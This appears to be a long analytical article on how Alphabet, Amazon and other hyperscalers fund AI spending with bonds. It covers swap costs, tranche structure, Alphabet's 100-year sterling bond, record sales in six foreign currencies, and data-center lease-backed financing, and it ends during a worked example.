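A floating rate is a short-term interest rate that resets regularly. For dollars it is usually the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), based on overnight loans secured by US government debt. The other terms are:

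- **s** is the spread the bond pays over the foreign floating rate.
- **b** is the cross-currency basis, an adjustment to the foreign interest in the swap. It is often negative when many investors and companies want to exchange that currency for dollars.
- **k** converts a yearly payment in the foreign currency into a yearly dollar payment with the same value today.

The company receives the foreign floating rate plus b from the bank but owes its bondholders the foreign floating rate plus s. This leaves it short by s − b each year, and it pays the bank extra dollars to cover the gap. A negative basis widens the gap. The ratio k is the present value of one euro a year until maturity divided by the present value of one dollar a year over the same period. When euro rates are lower than dollar rates, k is a little above 1.

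The foreign interest rate affects the result only slightly, through k. A company saves money after the swap only if foreign investors accept a small enough spread or if the basis is favorable.

The examples below use fixed rates, so a dollar swap rate replaces the floating rate. The euro example starts with the 3.29% yield on an Alphabet bond due in 2031, quoted on June 3, 2026 in Börse Stuttgart's *Alphabet Inc. EO-Notes 2025(25/31)*. An Alphabet dollar bond due the same year yielded 4.20% in an undated quote in onvista's *Alphabet Inc. DL-Notes 2026(26/31) Chart*. The yen example starts with the 2.65% average coupon on Alphabet's May sale, which had an average maturity of eight years. The swap rates, both basis figures and the eight-year dollar yield are illustrative.

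| | Euro, 5 years | Yen, 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yield or coupon on the foreign bond | 3.29% | 2.65% |
| Foreign swap rate (illustrative) | 2.75% | 2.05% |
| Spread, s | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Basis, b (illustrative) | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| k | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Dollar swap rate (illustrative) | 3.70% | 3.90% |
| **Cost after the swap** | **4.36%** | **4.87%** |
| Cost of borrowing in dollars | 4.20% | 4.55% (illustrative) |

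For the euro bond, the calculation is 3.70 + 1.03 × (0.54 + 0.10) = 4.36. For the yen bond, it is 3.90 + 1.08 × (0.60 + 0.30) = 4.87.

The euro bond's yield is 0.91 percentage points below the dollar bond's, but after the swap it costs 0.16 points more. On €1 billion, the company pays about $49.7 million a year, compared with $47.9 million for the dollar bond. The yen bond's coupon is 1.9 points below the dollar yield, but the bond ends up costing about 0.3 points more.

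Small changes in the inputs can reverse these results. The euro bond would be cheaper than the dollar bond if European investors accepted a spread of 0.38 of a point instead of 0.54. For the yen bond to be cheaper, investors would have to accept about half the spread assumed in the table. Before Alphabet's yen sale, The Next Web's *Alphabet adds the yen to its bond programme* (2026) predicted that the bonds would cost comfortably less than dollar debt after a swap, but gave no figures for the spread or the basis. It also counted the lower yen coupon as a saving in interest, which is correct only if Alphabet keeps the debt in yen.

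A company that leaves its euro debt unswapped pays the lower coupon, but loses the benefit if the euro rises enough. In the euro example, a steady rise of about 0.9% a year, to $1.19 after five years, would cancel the whole saving. Euro revenue protects the company from that risk, but by using those future euros to repay bondholders, the company gives up the chance to sell them in advance at a better rate than today's.

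Foreign coupons are not always low. In November 2026, Alphabet sold two-year Hong Kong dollar bonds at a yield of 4.35% and ten-year bonds at 5.20%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so interest rates there tend to follow American ones.

A company may still have good reason to pay slightly more abroad. Suppose it needs $20 billion, and selling all of it in dollars would raise the spread on the whole sale by 5 basis points, or $10 million a year. If it can avoid that increase by selling $5 billion of the debt in euros, at 10 basis points more than the original dollar cost, it pays only $5 million a year extra. The bankers' argument for borrowing abroad therefore depends on how much the additional dollar debt would raise the spread on the rest, which companies and banks can only estimate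 before a sale.

### Why one sale has many maturities

Banks divide a large bond sale into tranches because different investors want different maturities. Alphabet's euro sale in May 2026 had six tranches, according to *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Alphabet.

| Due | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | €1.5 billion | 3.200% |
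| 2032 | €1.75 billion | 3.450% |
| 2034 | €1.5 billion | 3.625% |
| 2039 | €1.75 billion | 4.100% |
| 2045 | €1.25 billion | 4.500% |
| 2063 | €1.25 billion | 4.800% |

Banks and short-term bond funds are typical buyers of the shortest tranches because they may need their money back soon and want stable prices. Some prefer floating-rate bonds, whose coupons adjust when interest rates change. Alphabet has $500 million of these bonds due in 2028, paying SOFR plus 0.52%.

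Money market funds need even shorter debt. US rules generally limit them to debt that matures within about 13 months, so they mostly buy commercial paper, which companies issue to borrow for days or months. They can also buy longer bonds that are close to maturity. Alphabet can issue up to $25 billion of commercial paper but had none outstanding at the end of June, so it was not using this large group of lenders.

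Ordinary bond funds buy much of the debt in the middle of the maturity range. Many of them measure their results against an index of bonds with particular maturities, such as five to ten years. A single fifteen-year bond would suit few of these funds, even if the company wanted an average maturity of fifteen years.

Life insurers and pension funds are the main buyers of the longest bonds. If a pension fund owes £10 million a year for forty years, those payments are worth £150.5 million today at an interest rate of 6%, and £171.6 million at 5%. A fund holding £150.5 million in cash would therefore be £21.1 million short if the rate fell from 6% to 5%. Long bonds also rise in price when rates fall, so the fund can protect itself by choosing bonds with about the same duration as its pension payments, which is called liability matching.

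The Next Web expected demand for long bonds in Japan, where it said life insurers and pension funds didn't have enough high-quality ones. Yet Alphabet's yen bonds had an average maturity of only eight years, the shortest among the six currencies it borrowed in during the first half of 2026. Its longest yen bond runs to 2066, but most of the money must have come from much shorter ones.

Companies also benefit from selling several maturities. If all €9 billion of the May debt came due in 2030, Alphabet would have to find all the money at once, perhaps in a bad market. Spreading the repayments from 2030 to 2063 reduces that risk, but Alphabet pays 1.6 percentage points more on the longest bond than on the shortest.

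Long-term debt can outlast the equipment it pays for. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure by cost, and the company will have to replace them long before 2063. Borrowing for forty years makes more sense for land and buildings. Buyers of the longest bonds are relying on the business Alphabet will have decades after it replaces today's chips.

A large supply of long bonds can also affect other borrowers. In August, Alphabet offered dollar bonds in ten parts, with maturities from two to forty years. 张, in *无视AI资本支出担忧！Alphabet拟启动250亿美元发债，长端美债收益率急升*, reported that US government bond yields rose by 3 to 4 basis points after news of the sale, with the longest bonds affected most. News that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates also pushed up yields that day, so Alphabet was not the only cause. By November, insurers and pension funds were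 turning to technology companies' debt, and experts disagreed about the effect on interest rates, according to Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*

### Alphabet's 100-year bond

In February 2026, Alphabet sold £1 billion of bonds due in 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%, as part of a larger sterling sale. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Tech's First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) reported that no technology company had sold a bond this long since Motorola in 1997. *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) reported that only Oxford University, the Wellcome Trust and the French energy company EDF had sold a 100-year bond in sterling before.

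Companies rarely sell such bonds because investors worry about takeovers and obsolete technology, as The Edge Singapore explained. Motorola, for example, split in two in 2011, and the following year Google bought the half that made phones.

While Alphabet's bond sale was still open, investors had ordered more than £5.75 billion of a tranche then expected to raise £750 million, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*. Lyon put the final orders at ten times the amount on offer. Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, thought Alphabet was trying to reach every possible type of lender.

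In City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears*, Greg Venizelos of the wealth manager St James's Place called demand "solid rather than exceptional" because the bond was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. If investors had really wanted ten times as many bonds at that price, they should have bid the price up once trading began, so some of the orders were probably inflated.

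#### How little the last 70 years add

For a bond that trades at face value and pays interest once a year, duration is

(1 − (1 + y)^−n) ÷ y,

where y is the yield and n is the number of years to maturity. At a yield of 6.125%, the results are:

| Maturity | Duration |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 13.6 |
| 100 years | 16.3 |
| Never repaid | 16.3 |

The last 70 years of the century bond add only 2.7 to its duration, so an investor could get the same protection against falling interest rates by buying £1.20 of thirty-year bonds for every £1 of the century bond.

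The extra years matter little because distant payments are worth little today. Discounted at 6.125%, the £100 that Alphabet will repay in 2126 has a present value of 26 pence. The first 30 years of interest account for about £83 of each £100 invested, and all later payments for about £17. The bond therefore carries almost the same interest-rate risk as one that Alphabet never has to repay.

Alphabet's sterling bonds from February have an average maturity of 31 years, but the average would be about half that without the century bond.

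#### The fall in price

Alphabet sold the bond at slightly below face value. On July 23, buyers were offering 89.978 pence per pound of face value, the first time the price had fallen below 90, according to 钛媒体's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*. That is a loss of nearly 10% in just over five months. Lyon, writing at about the same time, put the loss at more than 7%.

At a price of 89.978 pence, the bond yielded about 6.8%, up almost 0.7 of a percentage point since the sale. A thirty-year bond with the same coupon and the same rise in yield would have lost about 8.6%, so most of the loss came from owning long debt in general, and the extra 70 years added less than 1.5 percentage points.

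钛媒体 also reported that the price could fall by nearly 15 pence if the yield rose by another percentage point. That figure seems to be a percentage, not an amount in pence. The bond's duration at that price was about 14.6, which implies a loss of about 14.6%, or 13 pence on a price of 90 pence. The actual loss would be smaller, about 11.5 pence, because duration shrinks as yields rise.

The century bond's price fell because war with Iran raised fears of inflation and pushed up British government bond yields, and because investors grew more worried about AI spending and the debt that pays for it. The bond's spread over its benchmark rate reached a high of 139.8 basis points. Government bond yields were still high in September, when Britain sold thirty-year debt at a yield of 5.8168%, the highest at any of its bond sales since comparable records began in 1998, according to Business Quarter's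 *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026).

If an Alphabet bond loses value because government bond yields rise, the present value of the pensions a fund owes usually falls too, so a fund that has matched its bonds to its pensions loses little overall. If the bond falls because investors trust Alphabet less, the fund has a real loss, because it still owes the same pensions.

#### Should an investor buy it?

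An investor who wants long sterling debt from Alphabet could instead have bought its bond due in 2058, which has a coupon of 5.875%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The century bond pays 0.25 percentage points more a year, but Alphabet will repay each £100 borrowed 68 years later.

If both bonds cost £100 and the investor reinvests the century bond's extra 25 pence a year at 6.125%, that money will grow to about £23 by 2058. The century bond will do at least as well as the shorter bond if its price in 2058 is £77 or more, which requires investors to accept a yield of about 8% or less from Alphabet at that time.

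This is a reasonable bet for an insurer that expects Alphabet to remain a strong borrower for 32 years. The insurer collects more income and gets slightly more duration from each pound invested. It can also sell the bond whenever it finds a buyer, so it does not need to believe Alphabet will exist in 2126.

The case against buying the century bond is that Alphabet could weaken before 2058. If it could still pay its debts, the owner of the shorter bond would receive £100 on the due date, while the owner of the century bond would have to sell at the market price. Alphabet can also keep borrowing in the meantime, adding to the claims on the company. Michael Teig, a credit strategist at UniCredit, wrote in July that wider spreads had revived debate about whether the hyperscalers' business models could support their spending. An extra quarter of a percentage point a year is modest compensation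 for that uncertainty, especially when a somewhat larger holding of thirty-year bonds offers the same protection against falling rates.

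## Finding buyers outside the dollar market

Between February and September 2026, Amazon and Alphabet sold bonds ten times in six currencies other than the US dollar, raising about $72 billion. Seven of the ten sales set a size record in their market.

| Month | Borrower | Amount | Billions of US dollars | Tranches | Maturities in years | Orders per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alphabet | £5.5 billion | 7.5 | 5 | 3 to 100 | 4.4 |
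| February | Alphabet | CHF 3.055 billion | 4.0 | 5 | 3 to 25 | – |
| March | Amazon | €14.5 billion | 16.8 | 8 | 2 to 38 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| May | Alphabet | €9 billion | 10.4 | 6 | 4 to 37 | 2.8 |
| May | Alphabet | C$8.5 billion | 6.1 | 4 | 5 to 30 | – |
| May | Amazon | CHF 2.82 billion | 3.6 | 6 | 3 to 25 | – |
| May | Alphabet | ¥576.5 billion | 3.6 | 7 | 3 to 40 | – |
| June | Amazon | C$14 billion | 10.0 | 5 | 3 to 30 | 2.0 |
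| August | Alphabet | A$5.5 billion | 3.9 | 6 | 3 to 20 | 3.3 |
| September | Amazon | £4.25 billion | 5.8 | 4 | 3 to 19 | 2.5 |

(Dollar values use exchange rates from around the time of each sale. Alphabet's euro and Canadian dollar sales use the rates from Amazon's sales in those currencies. The last column mixes final order totals with earlier, higher ones, and all of them may include inflated orders.)

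### Euros

Amazon first borrowed in euros in March. Its banks aimed to raise at least €10 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, and sold €14.5 billion of bonds. GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* reported that this was the largest euro bond sale by any company. Amazon sold the bonds in eight tranches, more than any company had previously sold at once in the region.

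Investors probably ordered between €28 billion and €34 billion of Amazon's euro bonds, about twice what Amazon sold, compared with more than three times the amount sold for its dollar bonds. The euro figure is an estimate, made by subtracting dollar orders from the $158 billion of total demand that IFR reported for both. *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts final dollar orders at nearly $120 billion, which leaves about $39 billion for the euro bonds. Transport Topics reported $126 billion of dollar orders during the sale, which would leave $32 billion.

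Amazon also paid a somewhat higher yield than Alphabet, according to GlobalCapital. Alphabet's credit rating is one notch higher, and European investors already knew the company as a borrower. Alphabet first sold euro bonds in the spring of 2025, raising €6.75 billion after orders peaked at €31.5 billion, GlobalCapital's *Alphabet raises €6.75bn after searching euro market for first time* reported. It raised another €6.5 billion that November, and the combined total made it the year's biggest borrower in the euro market.

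When Alphabet returned to the euro market in May 2026, it offered at least €3 billion of bonds and sold €9 billion. For the longest bonds, due in 2063, the banks first suggested a spread of about 205 basis points over mid-swaps, a benchmark based on swap rates. Rakhrai (2026), in *Alphabet's euro bond offering sees strong demand*, put orders above €25.2 billion. That is more than the €18.3 billion reported elsewhere, perhaps because the two totals come from different points in the sale. Even the higher figure is only 2.8 times the amount sold, compared with 4.7 times for Alphabet's first euro sale.

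In a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore, Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at Muzinich, said he thought the hyperscalers were paying extra because investors worried about the volume of new bonds, not necessarily because of the companies' finances. A fund buying such bonds could therefore earn a higher spread without lending to riskier companies.

The euro market is also large enough for other borrowers to sell bonds alongside a hyperscaler. In the week of Alphabet's €9 billion sale, banks and other financial companies sold more than €21 billion of their own euro bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Fear not the hyperscalers*. The bankers handling a bond sale for the Dutch bank ING debated whether to compete with Alphabet on the same day, and ING went ahead that Tuesday.

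### Sterling and Swiss francs

Alphabet's £5.5 billion sale in February was the largest ever corporate bond sale in sterling. The British utility National Grid set the previous record of £3 billion in 2016, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Investors placed £24 billion of orders, also a record. The three-year bonds paid 45 basis points more than British government bonds.

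British pension funds and insurers make sterling a good market for long-term borrowing, and Alphabet raised 41% of the money with bonds maturing in more than 30 years, including its 100-year bond. Asset managers and hedge funds bought bonds with other maturities. Gulf Times' *Alphabet seeks $9.4bn from pound, Swiss franc bond sales* reported that Jack Daley of TwentyFour Asset Management expected the sale's size to create more demand because Alphabet would become a larger part of the bond index.

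By the time Amazon sold its first sterling bonds in September, British borrowing costs had risen. It raised £4.25 billion and sold nothing longer than 19 years. Credit Flow Research's *Amazon.com £4.25bn 3yr, 6yr, 12yr & 19yr Sr Unsec* (2026) lists the spreads that the banks first suggested and those they finally set:

| Maturity | Amount | First spread over government bonds | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
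| 3 years | £1.25 billion | about 70 basis points | 53 |
| 6 years | £1 billion | about 90 | 75 |
| 12 years | £1 billion | about 105 | 90 |
| 19 years | £1 billion | about 110 | 93 |

The banks cut the spread by 15 to 17 basis points on every tranche, and Euronext put final orders at £10.65 billion, down from about £12 billion. Yields still ranged from about 5.2% to 6.7%, so Amazon was not borrowing in Britain for low interest rates.

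Low rates attract companies to Switzerland. Alphabet's CHF 3.055 billion bond sale in February narrowly beat the CHF 3 billion record held by the drug maker Roche. It paid only 0.427% on its three-year bonds and 1.8675% on the longest, due in 2051, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Amazon followed in May with CHF 2.82 billion in six tranches, a record number for a sale in francs.

These sales are very large for the Swiss market. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet's Debut* (2026), Christian Spahn of Deutsche Bank put corporate bond sales in the first weeks of the year at CHF 5.5 billion, and Alphabet accounted for more than half. Spahn saw a realistic chance that total sales would exceed CHF 25 billion in 2026, far more than usual, with foreign companies selling most of the bonds. Deutsche Bank helped sell both companies' franc bonds, so it had a reason to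 promote the market.

### Yen

In May, Alphabet sold ¥576.5 billion of bonds, the largest yen sale by a foreign company. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway had held the record since 2019 with ¥430 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026). The amounts for each maturity come from Davis Polk's *Alphabet ¥576.5 billion debut Yen notes offering*, published by the law firm that advised the banks:

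| Maturity | Billions of yen | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 135.5 | 1.965% |
| 5 years | 200.5 | 2.412% |
| 7 years | 123.2 | 2.822% |
| 10 years | 64.9 | 3.189% |
| 15 years | 19.1 | 3.713% |
| 30 years | 9.3 | 4.395% |
| 40 years | 24.0 | 4.599% |

Alphabet's five-year yen bonds paid 50 basis points over mid-swaps, according to Fukase in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer*. The ten-year bonds paid about half a percentage point more than Japanese government debt. Taketoshi Tsuchiya, president of Fujiwara Capital, told Fukase that American investors had probably bought about as much hyperscaler debt as they could, while Japanese investors still wanted higher yields from well-known companies.

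Only 6% of the bonds mature in 30 years or more, despite the demand expected from life insurers, and 58% mature within five years. So most of the money probably came from investors that prefer shorter bonds, such as banks and ordinary bond funds. The Japanese bank Mizuho, which helped run the sale, said demand was strong among domestic and international investors.

According to its *Form 8-K* (2026), Alphabet registered the yen bonds with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and issued them under a 2016 contract with an American trustee, Bank of New York Mellon. Bankers usually call this a global yen bond. The Next Web instead called it a samurai bond, which is a yen bond that a foreign borrower sells in Japan's domestic market under Japanese rules. Alphabet also filed papers in Japan, which may explain the confusion.

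The distinction matters for the bank selling the bonds because a samurai bond would have required a separate set of Japanese documents. Alphabet could instead reuse its dollar and euro bond contracts, which investors in London and New York already knew.

### Canadian dollars

A maple bond is a Canadian dollar bond sold by a foreign company. Alphabet set a record for Canadian corporate bonds in May by selling C$8.5 billion, and Amazon sold C$14 billion in June. Each company raised about a third of its money with 30-year bonds. Amazon paid 40 basis points over Canadian government bonds on its three-year bonds and 110 basis points over on its 30-year bonds, according to Smith.

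Canadian investors had few ways to lend to technology companies before these sales. Giampiero D'Agnillo, who manages corporate bonds at iA Financial, said that local financial and infrastructure companies had dominated the Canadian bond market (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Big Tech's AI buildout is upending Canada's bond market*). Investors that already owned plenty of bonds from Canadian banks and pipeline companies could diversify by buying Amazon's.

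A change to the FTSE Canada Universe Bond Index also helped. Since early 2025, the index has included newly issued maple bonds, so index funds have to buy them. D'Agnillo thinks the change has forced some investors to study companies they had ignored.

Amazon's sale was still hard for the market to absorb. Its 30-year tranche alone was C$4.75 billion, while the Canadian government usually auctions C$3 billion of 30-year bonds at a time. Fund managers sold long-dated utility bonds and Alphabet bonds to pay for their Amazon purchases, according to Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*. Chris Whelan of TD Securities expected every new bond sale to "feel a bit heavier for the next month".

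Amazon and Alphabet also account for most of the Canadian market's growth in 2026. Companies sold C$84.5 billion of Canadian dollar bonds in the first half of the year, up from C$49.9 billion a year earlier, according to LSEG data cited in Balakrishnan. Without Amazon and Alphabet, the total would have been C$62 billion, and growth would have been 24% instead of almost 70%.

### Australian dollars

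In August, Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of kangaroo bonds, which are Australian dollar bonds that foreign borrowers sell in Australia. The previous corporate record was Apple's A$2.25 billion sale in 2015, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet had planned to raise about A$5 billion but borrowed more after orders passed A$18 billion. It offered three- and five-year bonds at fixed or floating rates, and 10- and 20-year bonds at fixed rates.

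This was a large sale for Australia, especially at the longer maturities. Shan Kwee, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, recalled in *Google Bounds into the Kangaroo Market* (2026) that a decade earlier a A$1 billion corporate bond seemed enormous and bonds of ten years or more were rare. Australian banks and the French utility EDF had opened the way for Alphabet by selling 20-year bonds during the previous year. Alphabet's 20-year bonds yielded 6.98%.

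Australia's compulsory retirement savings system, known as superannuation, gives fund managers a steady flow of new money to invest. RMIT's *Could Australia become a capital hub for global corporate finance?* (2026) points out that superannuation funds could lend to Alphabet without taking on US dollar risk or paying to convert currencies. The law firm Allens (2026) noted that investors in Asia also buy Australian dollar bonds.

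Alphabet had to pay a little more on its first Australian dollar bonds than on its US dollar bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Alphabet floods Kangaroo market with record A$5.5bn debut*. Investors who can buy Alphabet's debt only in Australian dollars might have accepted less, so at least some buyers were probably comparing the bonds with its US dollar debt.

### What changes for the bank

Much of the legal work for dollar bonds carries over to other currencies, so a bank can add euros, sterling, yen or Canadian dollars without starting again from new contracts. Alphabet registered its bonds in all four currencies with the SEC, as it does its dollar bonds. Amazon's sterling bonds are also registered with the SEC, follow New York law and trade on Nasdaq's bond exchange.

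Selling bonds in Switzerland and Australia takes more separate work. Alphabet did not register its Swiss franc bonds with the SEC, and the lead bank was the Geneva branch of BNP Paribas. The company received its pounds three days after the February announcement but waited three weeks for its francs. Kangaroo bond contracts fall under Australian law, according to Kwee, so banks also need Australian lawyers.

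Investor habits vary more than the documents do. The sales with published tranche sizes differ widely in how much of the debt is short and how much is very long:

| Sale | Due within 5 years | Due in 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, sterling | 14% | 41% |
| Amazon, sterling | 29% | 0% |
| Alphabet, Swiss francs | 30% | 0% |
| Alphabet, euros, May | 17% | 14% |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars | 18% | 32% |
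| Amazon, Canadian dollars | 27% | 34% |
| Alphabet, yen | 58% | 6% |

A company that wants to borrow for 30 years can raise more in Canada or Britain than in Japan. Market conditions can outweigh these investor habits, as the difference between the two sterling sales suggests. Rob Brown, co-head of Canadian debt capital markets at RBC, told Balakrishnan that the bank helps companies such as Amazon compare possible deal sizes and prices across the American, European and Canadian markets.

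Time zones make it harder to sell in several currencies at once. Banks like to price the most influential sale first, but Europe closes while New York is still trading. IFR reported that in February Alphabet's banks opened the sterling and franc sales first, then added dollars when the American day began. According to Bloomberg, the banks finished the dollar sale on Monday and the European sales afterward. Both accounts can be right if the banks announced the European bonds first and priced them last. For the yen sale, Alphabet's executives stayed up all night to speak to investors in Tokyo, Bloomberg reported.

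### Are the buyers really new?

A foreign sale relieves the US dollar market only if its buyers would not otherwise have bought Amazon's or Alphabet's US dollar bonds. A Canadian index fund that may own only Canadian dollar bonds meets this condition. A global fund in New York may not, because it can buy Amazon's Canadian dollar bonds, swap the payments into US dollars and then buy fewer of Amazon's next US dollar bonds. If the fund's limit on Amazon debt covers all currencies, it can't hold more of that debt just because Amazon borrows abroad.

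Banks know who received the bonds but do not seem to have published a breakdown by country or type of investor for any of the ten sales. The closest substitute comes from Statistics Canada, which recorded that Canadians bought C$12.82 billion of American corporate bonds in June, the highest monthly total on record, according to The Logic (2026). Amazon sold its C$14 billion of bonds that month.

If the agency's figure includes Canadian-dollar bonds issued by American companies, as it probably does, Canadians must have bought a large part of Amazon's sale. The figure does not show exactly how much, because it covers every American company and every currency, and Canadians may have bought some bonds while selling others.

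Some buyers sold other bonds to pay for their purchases. Canadians sold a net C$9.9 billion of US government bonds in the first half of the year, and some of that money may have gone into corporate debt. The managers who sold Alphabet's bonds to buy Amazon's gave Amazon a new source of money without increasing what they lent to hyperscalers as a group, while those who sold utility bonds moved money from another industry into AI.

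Price changes offer weaker evidence. *The New Era of Hyperscalers Issuance*, by the Canadian asset manager CI Global Asset Management, reports that Canadian spreads widened by one basis point after Alphabet's sale and two after Amazon's, compared with about six in the US since the end of April. The smaller Canadian increases might mean that Canadian buyers are largely separate from American ones, but the Canadian numbers appear to cover all investment-grade corporate bonds, while the American one covers particular bond issues over a longer period. CI's funds have also owned both companies' bonds.

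There are signs that bonds sold in other currencies attract both new buyers and investors who already buy the dollar bonds. Amazon's banks closed the sterling order book at 1 p.m. in London, which is 8 a.m. in New York, so they were relying mainly on investors with staff in Europe, but these include large American fund managers with London offices. The yen order book passed through London and New York after Tokyo, and Mizuho mentioned international demand, so Japanese investors did not buy everything. In Australia, a superannuation fund may already own Alphabet's dollar bonds through a global fund that protects it against currency changes.

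The evidence of new money is strongest for Canada, where local index funds had to buy the bonds and the purchase data are consistent with that. Much of the demand elsewhere may well have been new too, but nobody outside the banks can reliably estimate how much. If half of the $72 billion came from investors who would not have bought the dollar bonds, borrowing abroad added $36 billion to what Amazon and Alphabet could raise. If three-quarters did, it added $54 billion.

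### How much more these markets can lend

Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* (2026) put hyperscalers' bond sales in European currencies at $48 billion for 2026 so far, more than three times the total for all of 2025. Amazon's and Alphabet's six European sales through September also come to $48 billion, so Apollo's count probably includes only these two companies and predates Meta's euro sale in November.

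Over the same period, hyperscalers sold about $156 billion of dollar bonds:

| Borrower | Dollar bond sales in 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | February and August | 44 |
| Amazon | March and July | 62 |
| Meta | April | 25 |
| Oracle | Early in the year | 25 |

(The August figure comes from The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) and Amazon's July figure from Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*.)

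The dollar bond sales, excluding Alphabet's in August, add up to $132 billion. This equals Vanguard's total through July and confirms that Vanguard counted only dollar bonds. For every $100 that the group borrowed in dollars, Amazon and Alphabet raised about $46 in foreign currencies, including $31 in European ones.

Bond sales abroad could cover a substantial part of the hyperscalers' cash shortfall. Invesco's Matt Brill expects the group's free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027. If Amazon and Alphabet sold another $72 billion of bonds abroad that year, they would cover 36% of the shortfall. If only half of that money came from new buyers, that half would cover 18% without competing with dollar bonds for the same investors.

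Selling the same amount every year may be difficult because the two companies already account for a large share of some markets:

| Market | Sold by Amazon and Alphabet in 2026 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen | ¥576.5 billion | ¥1.6 trillion sold by foreign borrowers, January to mid-May | 36% |
| Canadian dollars | C$22.5 billion | C$84.5 billion sold by companies, first half | 27% |
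| Swiss francs | CHF 5.9 billion | CHF 25 billion of corporate bonds forecast for the year | 24% |
| Euros | €23.5 billion | About €105 billion of net corporate sales for the year | 22% |
| Australian dollars | A$5.5 billion | A$60 billion sold by foreign borrowers to late July | 9% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the markets, because each compares the two companies with a different group of borrowers. The euro figure is based on BNP Paribas's forecast that net sales will grow by 83% to €192 billion in 2027, which implies about €105 billion for 2026. The yen share is correct only if the ¥1.6 trillion total includes Alphabet's sale. The Australian comparison includes foreign governments and banks, the traditional borrowers in that market, so Alphabet's share of corporate bonds alone must be much higher.

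Local investors limit how much of each company's debt they hold, just as American investors do. According to CI, a single sale had made Amazon the seventh-largest borrower in the Canadian market by late June. To raise another C$14 billion there, Amazon would have to sell to investors who already own its bonds or who chose not to buy the first time.

GlobalCapital argued in *Alphabet should build the Kangaroo market, not drain it* that Alphabet should instead sell smaller amounts in Australia more often, at a range of maturities. Investors would then have less reason to save their cash for the next huge sale, and smaller companies would find it easier to borrow. One banker told the publication that companies of Alphabet's size had some "social responsibility" to develop the market.

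The suggestion of smaller sales makes sense for Australia, but it could aggravate bond investors' complaint in every market that the hyperscalers keep coming back to borrow more without warning. Smaller sales would reassure investors only if Alphabet also told them roughly how much it planned to borrow. Alphabet would raise less money each time, whereas one large sale can raise A$5.5 billion in a day.

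The companies can also borrow in new currencies. In November, Alphabet sold bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, having already added Australian dollars. The Next Web had described Alphabet's program in May as "essentially complete" after the yen, and the Hong Kong and Singapore markets as too small to be convenient. The remaining markets are mostly small, so a company would need to borrow in many of them to raise as much as Amazon did in one euro sale.

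Euros offer the most room for growth. The low end of BNP Paribas's forecast for American borrowers in 2027 is €80 billion. If large technology companies accounted for half of that, they would sell €40 billion, compared with the €23.5 billion that Amazon and Alphabet sold in 2026. European investors would have to lend much more to the same few companies and may ask for higher yields, as Amazon found when it paid more than Alphabet in March.

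## Bonds backed by data center leases

Smaller data center companies cannot borrow worldwide on their own credit as Amazon and Alphabet do. TeraWulf and Cipher Digital, for example, moved into data centers from bitcoin mining. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so they own sites with the large power connections that AI companies also need. But a data center on such a site can cost billions of dollars, and few lenders would lend a bitcoin miner that much.

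Lenders are more willing to finance a data center if a company like Amazon has agreed to rent it for ten or fifteen years. A strong tenant can cut the cost of financing by about half, according to McMorrow and Franklin (2026) in *«مورغان ستانلي» مهندس تمويل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article that Al Bayan carried in Arabic. Mo Assomull, co-head of investment banking at Morgan Stanley, described the choice as between an interest rate in the mid-to-high single digits and double that, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *AI烧钱背后，华尔街发明了一门新生意* (2026).

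### How the money moves

The operator first sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a subsidiary that owns one project and borrows against it. The subsidiary signs a lease with the tenant, usually before the building is finished, and the tenant starts paying rent only when the building is ready. Large technology companies often sign triple-net leases, under which the tenant also pays for property taxes, insurance and maintenance, so the owner's income is easier to predict.

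The subsidiary then sells a bond. Investors pay the full amount at once, although the builders need it over a year or more. Part of the money goes into a reserve for paying interest until rent begins, and most of the rest goes into an account for construction costs.

Once the tenant moves in, the rent goes into an account that an agent for the bondholders can take over if necessary. The subsidiary must spend the rent in a fixed order. Running costs come first, then interest and principal on the bond, then any money needed to refill the reserve. The owner can take what remains.

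Lenders measure the safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's income after running costs divided by the interest and principal due over the same period. If that income is $125 million and the payments due are $100 million, the ratio is 1.25, so income could fall by 20% and still cover the payments.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator spends $1 billion on a data center and raises $900 million of that with a five-year bond paying 7%. Construction takes one year, and the tenant then rents the building for ten. The $1 billion includes a reserve of $111 million, enough to pay the interest during construction and half a year of debt service afterwards.

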